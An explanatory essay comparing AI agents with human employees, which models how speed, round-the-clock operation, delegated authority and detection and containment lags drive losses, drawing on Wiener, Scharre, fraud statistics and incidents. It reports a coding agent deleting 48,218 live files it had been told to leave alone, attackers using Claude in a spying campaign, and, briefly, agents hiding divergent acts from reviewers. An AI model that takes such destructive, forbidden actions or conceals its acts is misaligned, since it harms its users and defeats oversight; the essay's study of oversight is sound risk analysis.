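# Speed, continuous operation and delegated authority: AI agents compared with human employees

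## How losses depend on speed, authority and time to detection

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, without a person directing each step. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork, which they used to assign only to employees. Both sometimes act in ways the organisation doesn't want. An employee may misread a policy, cut corners or steal, and an agent may misread an instruction or reach its goal in a way nobody approved. A common argument is that such behaviour is more dangerous in an agent, because it acts faster, works continuously and has broader permissions than one employee. The strength of this argument depends on how long the problem lasts before somebody notices and stops it.

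Suppose a clerk in an accounts office matches each supplier's invoice to its purchase order and releases about 10 payments an hour, while an AI agent doing the same job releases 1,000. Both are told to hold any invoice that exceeds the order and ask the buyer about it. Both pay such an invoice by mistake about once in every hundred payments, and the average overpayment is €50. For any single payment, the firm has no reason to prefer one to the other.

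The firm is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an employee or agent acts. The term comes from agency theory, which Eisenhardt (1989), in *Agency Theory*, described as the study of relationships in which one party delegates work to another. Agency theory also calls the clerk an "agent", but here the word means only the AI software. An overpayment is a *divergent act*, an act that departs from what the principal wanted or authorised, whether by error or by intent. The *detection lag* runs from the first divergent act until a person or monitoring system detects the problem. The *containment lag* runs from detection until the employee or agent can do no further harm, for example because the clerk's manager has suspended his login or an engineer has revoked the agent's access key. If the finance director can accept a loss of €2,500, the *intervention window* runs from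 the first divergent act until the damage passes €2,500. Detection and containment must both be complete within that window.

*Delegated authority* is everything the principal lets an employee or agent do, including anything its credentials permit that nobody intended. If the payment login can also be used to change suppliers' bank details, that power is part of the delegated authority, whatever the job description says. *Review capacity* is the number of acts that supervisors or monitors can properly check in an hour. *Span of control* is the number of people or processes that one person can direct at once.

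Jensen and Meckling's 1976 definition, as TheoryHub's *Agency costs* gives it, treats the costs of delegation as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding (giving assurances of good conduct), and the residual loss that remains because their interests diverge. The overpayments are residual loss, and the wages of whoever spot-checks the invoices are monitoring costs. The sum has no term for time, which is where a clerk and a machine differ most.

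### Wiener on control that comes too late

The classic statement of the timing problem is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He argued that people might be able to change a machine's course in theory but still act too late for it to help. This challenged the assumption of his day that people can always intervene because nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in. Machines already worked far faster than people over a limited range of tasks. Even a machine no cleverer than its operators could therefore finish a task before they understood what it was doing, and criticism after that point changes nothing. His example is a car that hits a wall before the driver can react to seeing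 it and stop.

Wiener concluded from this that, to ward off disaster, people's understanding of a machine has to develop in step with its performance. A stop button is not enough, because human action works by feedback, and a person who lacks information has no basis for deciding when to press it. Wiener drew a comparison with locomotor ataxia. Patients with this condition have sound muscles and motor nerves but no sense of where their limbs are, so they cannot stand up any more than paralysed patients can. A supervisor who has a working stop button but no timely news of what the machine is doing is in a similar position.

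Wiener's two illustrations correspond to the two lags. The fable of the sorcerer's apprentice shows a failure of containment. A boy sets an enchanted broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. He knows that something is wrong, but Wiener remarked that if he had searched his master's library for the charm to stop the broom, he might have drowned before he found it. The second illustration, a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum output, shows a failure of detection. Its owner can halt the line at any time, but unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The factory does not operate in milliseconds, but it produces bottles faster than the owner learns about his sales, so the speed that matters in Wiener's argument is speed relative to the principal's information.

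Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he argued that a machine has no will, that its apparent intentions are those of its programmer, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". All of this could be true of the bottle factory, which produced the maximum output its owner had asked for. Samuel's reply concerns whether machines have purposes of their own, which the timing argument does not assume. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's fears of automation "largely unjustified" because computers had by then made a large positive contribution. That is a fair point about the computers of those decades, but it does not address what happens when an operator's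 information lags behind a machine's actions.

### Damage potential and the three types of human control

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses the term *damage potential* for the amount of damage that a failing system could do before a person could correct it. This quantity can be compared across systems. Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was writing about weapons that select their own targets, but he began with autonomous systems of every kind, including thermostats and cars.

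How long a failure can run depends partly on how a person supervises the machine, and Scharre distinguished three arrangements. With a human *in the loop*, the machine performs a task and then waits for approval before continuing. In the accounts office, an agent might prepare each payment and wait for a supervisor to click. With a human *on the loop*, the machine continues unless the supervisor intervenes. Payments might go out while the supervisor watches a screen and can halt them. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can observe the machine and correct it in time. The agent might make payments all night, with the supervisor reading the totals at nine the next morning.

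These labels describe how a machine is supervised, not how sophisticated it is. A household thermostat runs with its owner out of the loop whenever the house is empty. If the thermostat is connected to the owner's phone, the owner is on the loop, but only while looking. Even a person with the formal power to intervene may not have real control. Scharre pointed out that a steering wheel in a self-driving car gives a passenger real control at low speed, but "merely the illusion of control" at highway speed in dense traffic, particularly if the passenger is not paying attention.

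For weapons, he listed what damage potential depends on. Each item has a counterpart in the accounts office:

- the inherent hazard of the task, which for payments is the cost of one wrong payment
- the time between failure and corrective action, which is the detection lag plus the containment lag
- the speed of engagements, or acts per hour
- "magazine depth", the total ordnance that the weapon carries, which corresponds to the money that the login can draw on
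- geographic reach, which corresponds to the number of accounts and systems that the credentials open.

Hazard, magazine depth and reach depend mostly on delegated authority. The firm sets them when it issues the agent's credentials, before the agent has made a mistake.

Scharre imagined four anti-radar weapons with the same seeker and targeting algorithm, so that all four would mistake the same friendly radar for a hostile one. The HARM, a homing missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked out, so it can hit a wrong target only if one lies in its narrow field of view in that time. The Harpy, a munition that circles over a wide area until it finds a radar, stays up for more than two and a half hours, so it has more chances to find a wrong target, but it can hit only one. A hypothetical drone that asks for approval before each strike would waste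 at most a missile or so before its controller saw the problem. The same drone without the approval step could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and go on hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. The four weapons are equally prone to targeting errors but could do different amounts of damage, and the same is true of the clerk and the agent with the same error rate.

Scharre considered both the damage one system could do and the total damage that all identical systems in operation could do. A software flaw in one copy is probably present in every copy, so a whole fleet may fail in the same way at the same time. One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but people are more idiosyncratic, and Scharre thought it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make precisely the same mistake in the same way. This is plausible for people who use their own judgement, but less so for people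 who all follow the same faulty manual.

Scharre valued the person in the loop as a fail-safe who could limit the damage after a failure, and he did not claim that the person would prevent the first error. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The battery required human approval for each shot, but the operator accepted the computer's wrong identification of the aircraft and approved the shot. Scharre argued that human control still kept single accidents from growing into mass fratricide, since operators could halt the system once they saw that it had failed. The record only partly supports him. The army put its Patriots on standby after the Tornado was shot down, and nine days later a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 through a different chain of errors, which began with a false missile track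 and an operator who did not realise that his battery was set to fire automatically.

Plenty of data does not guarantee detection. According to Scharre, automatic safety systems and operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 responded within 13 seconds of the first fault. The operators then took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a second valve had stuck open. The control room had about 2,000 alarms. A repair tag hid the indicator light for the closed valve, and the light for the stuck valve had failed.

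### A simple model of expected loss

The illustrative model below uses numbers to show the effect of each difference between the clerk and the agent. It was made for this comparison and does not come from Wiener or Scharre. Its inputs are round figures chosen for easy arithmetic, not measured values.

Let *h* be the harm per divergent act, *r* the number of acts an hour, *q* the share of acts that are divergent, *p* the chance that someone notices a given divergent act, and *T* the number of hours that the employee or agent goes on working between notice and stop. Then

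expected loss = *h* × (1/*p* + *q* × *r* × *T*)

The first part is the number of divergent acts up to and including the first one that somebody notices. If each has the same independent chance *p* of being noticed, the average number is 1/*p*, just as it takes six throws of a die, on average, to get a one. The second part is the number of divergent acts that happen while the firm works out what to do. In *T* hours there are *rT* acts, and a share *q* of them diverge, so this number is *qrT*.

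Speed also affects *p* itself, because reviewers can check only so much. Call their review capacity *C* acts an hour, and let *p0* be the chance that a reviewer who checks a divergent act recognises it as one. If *C* is at least as large as *r*, reviewers can look at everything, and *p* equals *p0*. If *C* is smaller, they look at a fraction *C*/*r* of the acts, and

*p* = *p0* × *C*/*r*

Now suppose that *q* is 1%, *p0* is 10%, *C* is 100 acts an hour, and the firm stops the worker 24 hours after someone notices. An employee on an eight-hour day works for 8 of those hours, while an agent that never stops works for all 24.

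| Worker | Divergent acts up to first notice | Divergent acts from notice to stop | Expected loss | With *h* = €50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee, 10 acts an hour, 8 hours a day | 10 | 0.8 | 10.8*h* | €540 |
| AI agent, 1,000 acts an hour, 8 hours a day | 100 | 80 | 180*h* | €9,000 |
| AI agent, 1,000 acts an hour, day and night | 100 | 240 | 340*h* | €17,000 |
| The same agent with ten times the harm per act | 100 | 240 | 3,400*h* | €170,000 |

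The last row stands for wider authority: the agent's login covers invoices ten times as large, so that each error costs €500.

The firm notices the agent sooner than the employee, but by then the agent has committed ten times as many divergent acts as the employee has when he is noticed. The agent commits 10 divergent acts an hour and is noticed, on average, at the hundredth, after about 10 hours of work. The employee commits one every 10 hours and is noticed, on average, at the tenth, after about 100 hours, or twelve and a half working days. A supervisor who compared only the hours to detection would miss this difference and conclude that the agent was under better control.

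The lags in hours are misleading on their own because the intervention window, the time before losses reach the tolerable limit, is much shorter for the agent. With a tolerable loss of €2,500, or 50 overpayments of €50, the employee's window is about 500 working hours, roughly three months, and both lags fit easily within it. The agent's window is five hours, and on average nobody notices a problem until five hours after it closes. If each error loses €500 instead, the agent's window is half an hour.

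The formula also separates the effect of speed from the effects of limited review and slow stopping. If the firm built enough review capacity to check all 1,000 acts an hour, the round-the-clock agent's loss would fall from 340*h* to 250*h*. If the firm instead left review unchanged and cut the time from notice to stop to one hour, the loss would fall to 110*h*. Both measures together would reduce it to 20*h*. Full review and an instant stop would reduce it to 10*h*, slightly less than the employee's 10.8*h*, even though the agent works a hundred times as fast. In this model, a fast agent causes large losses only where checking or stopping fails to keep up with it, which is Wiener's condition expressed in numbers. The firm could also slow the agent to the 100 acts an hour that its reviewers can check, which is roughly what putting a human in the loop does. The loss would then be 34*h*, but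 the firm would give up nine tenths of the agent's output.

Continuous work causes larger losses than the table shows if the reviewers don't also work around the clock. The figure of 340*h* is based on their checking 100 acts an hour, day and night. If they work eight hours a day and nobody checks the acts from the other sixteen, the average number of divergent acts up to the first notice rises from 100 to 300, and the total loss rises to 540*h*. A one-day review backlog adds 0.8*h* to the employee's total and 240*h* to the round-the-clock agent's.

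Making the agent more reliable reduces only the second part of the formula, because the share *q* does not appear in the first. If the agent diverges once in 10,000 acts instead of once in 100, the second part falls from 240 acts to 2.4. The agent still commits 100 divergent acts, on average, before anyone notices, though this takes about six weeks of non-stop work. Scharre made a related point about the Patriot. Even if the weapon had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a friendly aircraft, a campaign with millions of encounters between batteries and friendly aircraft would be expected to produce hundreds of such accidents.

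Comparing one agent with one employee favours the employee, because an agent at 1,000 acts an hour does the work of a hundred clerks. If a hundred clerks share the same reviewers, who make 100 checks an hour in total, each clerk with the overpaying habit will cost 100.8*h* before the firm catches and stops him. The agent, on the same eight-hour day, costs 180*h*. The clerks are the safer choice if only one of them has the habit, and the agent is safer if two or more do, because the firm has to find each clerk separately. A sensible firm that caught one clerk would also warn the rest, which would shift the balance back towards the clerks. Running copies of the agent increases the loss, because ten identical agents under the same reviewers behave in the formula like one agent at 10,000 acts an hour. They cost 3,400*h*, even if the firm stops all ten together after the first notice.

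### Where the model fails

The formula treats divergent acts as independent, but real ones tend to share a cause. If the agent has misunderstood how one supplier quotes its prices, it will overpay that supplier every time. A reviewer with the same misunderstanding will pass those payments, so *p0* for this kind of error is close to zero and the first part of the formula has no useful limit. Correlation can also reduce the loss by helping detection, since forty overpayments to one supplier may form an obvious pattern in the monthly accounts even if no single payment looked odd. Intent makes detection harder, because an employee or agent that is hiding its divergent acts will choose the ones that reviewers are least likely to recognise.

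Even when acts are independent, losses vary widely around the average. The agent in the table has about a 5% chance of committing 300 divergent acts, three times the average, without anyone noticing. A firm that set aside only enough money for the average loss would sometimes have far too little.

Losses in the model also grow without limit, but real losses are limited by what the agent's credentials allow. If the payment account holds €5,000 and isn't refilled automatically, the agent cannot lose more than €5,000 through it, even where the table shows a larger loss, just as Scharre's drone is harmless once it has fired its last missile. Delegated authority therefore determines both how much harm each act can do and the maximum total loss. A fast agent may reach that maximum in an afternoon, whereas someone usually notices a slow employee long before he reaches it. Fraud statistics would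 be needed to tell how far this is true of employees who steal.

The most serious failures are acts that nobody can undo. If an agent's login allows it to delete the ledger and its backups, a single deletion does all the possible damage. The reviewers' skill and the speed of the stop then make no difference, because the intervention window has zero length. Wiener described this case as machine action "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete. He advised being quite sure, before starting the machine, that the purpose put into it is the one its owners really want.

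The debate over weapons, whose use is ordinarily irreversible, has moved in the same direction. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urged the Department of War to define appropriate human judgement throughout an engagement, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for time-critical defences, because an operator with less time can become a rubber stamp. At five seconds per act, one person working without pause could approve 720 acts an hour, which is still too few to keep up with the agent in the accounts office.

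## What limits the damage one employee can do

On average, the firm in the example notices its overpaying clerk after twelve and a half working days. Employees who steal usually go undetected for much longer. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries in which people defrauded their own employer. The ACFE collected the cases in 2025 by asking fraud examiners to describe the largest one each had recently investigated. The median scheme ran for 12 months before anyone detected it, and losses grew by about $9,400 a month.

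The median loss was only $104,000 despite a detection lag of a year, partly because people are slow and partly because employers restrict what each person can do. These two limits affect different terms of the loss formula, *h* × (1/*p* + *q* × *r* × *T*).

### Time, attention and the need for help

Employees go home at night, which shortens *T*, the hours worked between notice and stop. If the firm takes a day to suspend the clerk, his time off saves it only €80 because he works slowly. His hours matter more because he works while his supervisors do, which raises *p*, the chance that someone notices a divergent act. If he worked around the clock and nobody checked for 16 hours a day, he would commit three times as many divergent acts up to the first one noticed, as the agent does, and the expected loss would rise from €540 to €1,620. About a quarter of the employers in ACFE's study also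 made staff rotate jobs or take leave.

People also read, decide and type slowly at work, which keeps *r*, the number of acts an hour, low. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people process about 10 bits of information a second, although their senses gather roughly a billion. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The rate is similar for typing, movement, perception and memory, and it counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. In an example from *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a typist's choice of key counts, but how hard they press it does not, because that doesn't change the text.

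Suppose checking an invoice against its purchase order means taking in 2,000 bits of names, quantities and prices. At 10 bits a second this takes 200 seconds, so the clerk can properly check at most 18 invoices an hour. The figure of 2,000 bits is a guess, but even if the true figure were 200, the clerk could check at most 180 an hour, far short of the agent's 1,000.

This limit slows honest work more than theft, because a dishonest clerk doesn't have to read the invoices. Picking one payee out of a thousand and typing a five-digit amount requires about 27 bits of information, which takes him less than three seconds. If speed were the only limit, he could send more than 1,300 payments an hour. Most thieves take only a few thousand dollars a month, so something other than speed must be limiting them.

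One likely limit is that employees who steal have to hide what they take. Only 11% of the frauds in ACFE's study involved no concealment. Perpetrators created false paper documents in 39% of cases and altered genuine ones in 33%. People can think about only one thing at a time, which Zheng and Meister treat as a basic but unexplained fact about the brain, so a clerk cannot forge the paperwork for one theft while he carries out the next. Concealment therefore takes time away from stealing and lowers *r*.

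Concealing a theft also lowers *p*. In the accounts office, reviewers recognise one overpayment in ten. The median scheme by a staff-level employee lasted eight months, or about 1,280 working hours. If such an employee committed one divergent act every ten hours, as the clerk does, he would commit about 130 before anyone noticed, which implies a chance of detection below 1% for each act.

A person can get more done by directing others, but usually directs only a few. Harter's *Span of Control*, written for the polling company Gallup, reports that managers in the United States had an average of 12.1 people reporting to them in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier. A few very large teams raise this average, and the median is five or six. To match the agent's 1,000 payments an hour, a dishonest finance director would need a hundred clerks. With six clerks to a manager, he would also need about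 17 managers, all of whom would have to cooperate or fail to notice.

Anyone an employee asks to join a fraud could refuse and report him. Tips exposed 43% of the cases in the ACFE data, and 55% of those tips came from employees. Schemes with three or more perpetrators still lasted as long as those with one, a median of 12 months, although the risk of being reported should make large conspiracies shorter. The monthly loss was $27,000 for the larger schemes, compared with $4,600 for those with one perpetrator.

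ACFE suggests that people who work together can bypass controls more easily, which would offset the risk that one of them talks. Selection may also explain the pattern, since a conspiracy that ends when someone refuses to join never becomes an examiner's largest case. Either way, the need for accomplices is a weaker barrier than it appears. Almost half of the schemes had more than one perpetrator, though some accomplices were suppliers or customers rather than colleagues.

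### Approval ceilings, separation of duties and access

An approval ceiling is the largest payment that an employee can release alone. It caps *h*, the harm per act, and makes a thief split a large theft into several payments, each of which could be caught. Suppose the clerk's ceiling is €500, he wants to steal €10,000, and reviewers recognise one false payment in ten. Without the ceiling, he could send the money in one payment, with a 90% chance of going unnoticed. The ceiling means he needs 20 payments, and the chance that all of them pass is about 12%. As with honest errors, similarities between the payments could raise or lower that chance.

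Under separation of duties, no one person can both initiate and approve a payment, so a colleague has to release each payment the clerk enters. This raises *p*, because somebody looks at every payment, and it prevents the loss on any that the colleague stops. How much it helps against honest mistakes depends on how carefully the colleague looks. On average, an approver who recognises one overpayment in ten will let nine through before stopping one, while an approver who recognises half will let one through.

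The rule also makes theft harder, because the clerk must either deceive the approver every time or recruit him. It takes a second person's time on every payment. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, gives priority to controls that prevent losses in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). GAO's guidance on designing controls includes segregation of duties, another name for the same rule.

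Employers also restrict access to what each job requires. The clerk can't redirect a genuine supplier's money to himself if his login cannot change suppliers' bank details, or add a fake employee if it doesn't open the payroll system. These restrictions limit both *h* and the total amount within his reach. They can also raise *p* by making theft harder to hide. A clerk who cannot write to the ledger can't create false transactions in the accounting system, as perpetrators did in 19% of the ACFE cases, or delete or omit real ones, as they did in 12%.

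A shop till combines several of these limits. A cashier can ring up a sale, but normally only a supervisor can cancel a completed one. Theft through false refunds and cancelled sales had the lowest rate of loss of any scheme type ACFE measured, at $1,200 a month. False financial statements, which were most common among the upper-management cases, had the highest, at $41,700 a month. Access explains only part of this difference, because most purchases at a till are small and ACFE counted the size of the misstatement for false statements, which can far exceed the money anyone took.

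Many employers in the study lacked these restrictions or failed to enforce them. Examiners named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in a third of cases, and the override of existing controls in another 19%. These figures do not measure how often controls work, because the study does not include thefts that controls prevented.

### How long fraud lasts and what it costs

ACFE grouped the cases by the time from the start of the fraud to its detection.

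| Time to detection | Share of cases | Median loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months or less | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| More than 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

Losses rise roughly in proportion to how long the fraud lasts. Dividing each median loss by the midpoint of its time band gives about $8,000 to $15,000 a month for every band up to five years. This fits the formula's assumption that damage accumulates at a steady rate, but supports it only indirectly, because the bands contain different frauds rather than the same frauds followed over time. Long schemes may be large for another reason, such as the seniority of the people who run them.

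Losses rise sharply with seniority. Staff-level employees caused a median loss of $50,000 over 8 months, or $6,300 a month. For managers, the median was $125,000 over 14 months, or $8,900 a month. For owners and executives, it was $475,000 over 23 months, or $20,700 a month. An executive's scheme costs more than nine times as much as a staff member's because the employer loses money 3.3 times as fast and the scheme lasts 2.9 times as long.

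Wider authority is a likelier explanation than working speed or hours for the larger monthly losses executives cause, since executives do not read or type three times as fast as clerks and also need sleep. Authority lets them move more money with each act and leaves fewer people able to question them. If so, it would affect both how fast the employer loses money and how long the loss continues. ACFE's monthly rates for these groups equal the median loss divided by the median duration, so they can hide bursts of much faster theft.

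The time to detection also varied with the method. Schemes that employers found through surveillance or monitoring lasted a median of 6 months, compared with 7 for automated transaction monitoring, 8 for account reconciliation, 12 for tips, and 24 when the police notified the employer. ACFE concludes that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times as fast as passive ones.

The comparison between surveillance and police notification rests on few cases, since ACFE's breakdown of losses by detection method includes 34 frauds found through surveillance and 32 found through the police. The police may also mostly report schemes that had already escaped every internal check, in which case surveillance would not have shortened them by 18 months. Even the frauds found through surveillance took a median of half a year to detect.

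Similar doubts apply to the figures on controls. Frauds lasted a median of 8 months at employers with surprise audits, against 16 at those without. The median loss was $70,000 at employers that proactively monitored their data, against $150,000 at those that didn't. But the median loss was also half as large at employers with a written code of conduct, $100,000 against $200,000. A code alone is unlikely to halve losses, and employers that write one probably also watch their accounts more closely. The data show only that controls are "associated with" lower losses, which is how ACFE usually puts it, although it claims in one place in its full report that they "reduced" losses by more than a third.

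The way ACFE collected the cases also affects the figures. It included only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible, so undiscovered frauds are missing, however long they have lasted. It also asked each examiner for their largest case, which raises the typical loss. Examiners probably seldom see small thefts that a manager discovers in the first week and settles with a dismissal.

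Every case was also deliberate, so the study does not cover everyday carelessness or error, such as a clerk overpaying suppliers by mistake. His mistakes should be easier to recognise than a thief's because he forges nothing to cover them, but he also gains nothing from them that might make colleagues suspicious. In 84% of the ACFE cases the perpetrator showed at least one behavioural warning sign, most often living beyond their means. Careless errors could therefore last longer than a theft or be caught sooner.

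For deliberate fraud, at least, the typical loss stayed down mainly because the thief took money slowly, not because the employer caught the fraud early. Half of the schemes lasted a year or more. The pattern was similar six years earlier, when ACFE's *2020 Report to the Nations* put the typical case at 14 months, with a loss of $8,300 a month.

At a hundred times the current rate, losses would pass the median of $104,000 in three to four days. A scheme that fast would leave more traces, and someone would probably notice it sooner. But to keep the loss the same, the employer would have to detect and stop it about a hundred times sooner. Some designers of digital archives run their systems slowly on purpose for this reason. *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* explains that slow failure leaves time to recover.

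Some employers lose a lot even though the typical rate is slow. A fifth of the cases cost at least $1 million, and the average loss was $1,457,000, 14 times the median. Human limits on pace also apply only to work that people do themselves, so an employee who starts a faulty program can cause damage as fast as the program runs.

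## Speed of action

When a program finishes, the employee who started it has to work out what to do next, which is slow. An AI agent runs programs and also decides what to do after each one, often in a few seconds.

### What makes an agent fast

The language model inside an agent writes commands much faster than a person can type them. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) timed a model that reads each action an agent proposes and writes a short verdict on it. On one graphics card, the model wrote an average of 78 tokens (words or parts of words) in 1.57 seconds, about 50 a second.

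An AI agent sends commands directly to other software. To correct a supplier's address, an accounts clerk opens a program, searches for the record, clicks on a field and types. An agent can do the same with one *tool call*, a structured message that specifies which record to change and how. It can also change thousands of records with one decision by writing and running a short script.

An agent can make several tool calls at once, or start sub-agents that each work on part of a task. Cursor, which makes AI programming software, has tried this on a large scale. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes thousands of agents that made most of the changes to an experimental web browser. According to The Decoder, Cursor's browser swarm reached about 1,000 commits (saved sets of code changes) an hour, and a newer swarm reached 1,000 a second. Git, the standard program for recording such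 changes, could not record them fast enough, so Cursor built its own program.

People usually pause between deciding and acting, if only to type the command, and sometimes catch a mistake in that time. An agent has no such pause unless somebody adds an approval step. According to Cursor's figures in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the share of developers on its platform who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month.

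### Agent rates and human response times

*SAFETY SENTRY* also timed an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 over 277 steps in which it used a tool. Each step took 3.75 seconds on average, a rate of 960 steps an hour. That is close to the 1,000 payments an hour in the accounts office example, although in many steps an agent only reads information.

Agents can act faster in bursts. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign in which attackers used its model Claude for 80–90% of the work. At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". One command can make a scanning program send hundreds of requests, so Claude may have made far fewer decisions than requests.

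To stop an agent, a person has to see an alert, understand what is wrong, and find and use the control that stops the agent. Two incident logs from GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, give an idea of how long this takes. In *Database Outage on 2016/11/28 when project_authorizations had too much bloat* (2016), a colleague raised the alarm at 12:50, and engineers began looking for the cause 13 minutes later, when they logged in to the database server. In *2020-10-24* (2020), an automatic maintenance job began at 09:12, and the site went down four minutes later and stayed down until 10:25. The repair was one manual operation on one table, so the engineers probably spent most of the 69 minutes working out what was wrong.

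The table shows how much each system could do in the 13 minutes that GitLab's engineers needed to start looking.

| System | Rate | Acts in 13 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One GPT-5.5 agent (*SAFETY SENTRY*) | 1 step every 3.75 seconds | 208 |
| Claude in the spying campaign, at its peak (Anthropic) | at least 2 requests a second | at least 1,560 |
| Cursor's browser swarm (The Decoder) | 1,000 commits an hour | 217 |
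| Cursor's newer swarm (The Decoder) | 1,000 commits a second | 780,000 |

The acts in the table differ in size. One commit may contain the results of many steps, so the browser swarm did far more work than the single agent, even though the table gives similar numbers for both.

Speed matters less for most agents that companies use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of agents in commercial use, found that 66% were allowed to take minutes or longer to respond. Practitioners interviewed for the study still estimated that their agents were ten times as fast as humans. An agent ten times as fast as the clerk would make 100 payments an hour, and the firm's reviewers could check all of them. The hundredfold difference in the example is therefore possible with current technology but probably larger than the difference in most organisations today.

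Agents don't always react faster than people. *MX-AI* (2025) tested an agent that manages mobile phone networks and measured the time from a trigger to the start of an action. The agent's median was in the low teens of seconds, about the same as that of expert human operators. The agent ran on a modest local model, and newer agents may well be quicker. Even when an agent takes as long as an expert to start, it can then complete far more actions than the expert.

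### The deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026 a software developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. That is about 468 files a second. The post has since disappeared from Reddit, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that the deletion "allegedly" happened. The 103-second figure comes from logs that the developer published, according to *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz.

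The developer had asked for eleven repairs to software that analysed historical prices of stock options, and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten repairs went well. For the eleventh, the agent wrote a Python script to delete an old test copy that it had to replace. The copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live files. The agent had written the script not to follow symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but this did not cover junctions, so the script followed them and deleted the files it found there.

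Nobody could realistically have stepped in during those 103 seconds. The agent noticed the damage itself and told the developer, as TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports, but by then the script had also destroyed the contents and history of the project's local Git repository. A check would have been useful only before the script ran, and the reviewer would have had to know how Windows junctions differ from symbolic links, which many competent programmers don't.

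### Knight Capital

The best-documented case of damage at machine speed happened on 1 August 2012 and involved no AI. An automated system at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, flooded the market with unintended orders. The main record is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

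Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so orders with that setting started the old function on the eighth server, where it never registered that an order was complete.

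While handling 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. A trader who made the same mistake by hand, sending one unwanted order every ten seconds, would have sent 270 in that time. The SEC judged that the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

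From 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so anyone who understood the emails had almost an hour and a half to act. Nobody acted because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff generally did not review them.

Senior staff noticed at the market open that an unusually large position was building up in one of the firm's accounts, so the detection lag was short and most of the 45 minutes was containment lag. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where this one came from. The monitoring screen fell behind under the volume of trades and did not display the account's $2 million limit. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still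 trading. In one attempt they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and increased the losses.

Knight's staff saw the position, but they misunderstood the fault and lacked clear instructions for switching the router off. The supervisors of an AI agent that caused losses as quickly would face the same difficulties. But the router followed fixed rules, so the case is not evidence of whether an agent would be more or less likely to start such a failure, or whether it would notice that something had gone wrong.

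### Whether the speed belongs to the tool

Computers carry out commands quickly no matter who gives them, and human engineers have done serious damage with a single line of text. On 31 January 2017, a GitLab engineer who meant to empty the directory of a backup database emptied the main database's directory instead. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), he stopped the deletion a second or two after he noticed his mistake, but about 300 GB had already been deleted. GitLab (2017) had earlier reported that 4.5 GB remained. The site was down for about 18 hours.

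Four weeks later, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, entered part of a command incorrectly while fixing a billing problem. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2017) explains that the command removed far more servers than intended, including some that the S3 storage service needed to find its files. The engineer ran the command at 9:37 a.m., and S3 did not work normally again until 1:54 p.m. Other Amazon services that relied on S3 also failed.

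Amazon itself made this objection after the Financial Times linked its coding agent Kiro to an outage in December 2025, which lasted 13 hours according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon blamed a badly configured role and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool, "AI powered or not", or through manual action. Amazon had an interest in defending its product, but the two accidents of 2017 show that its general point is true.

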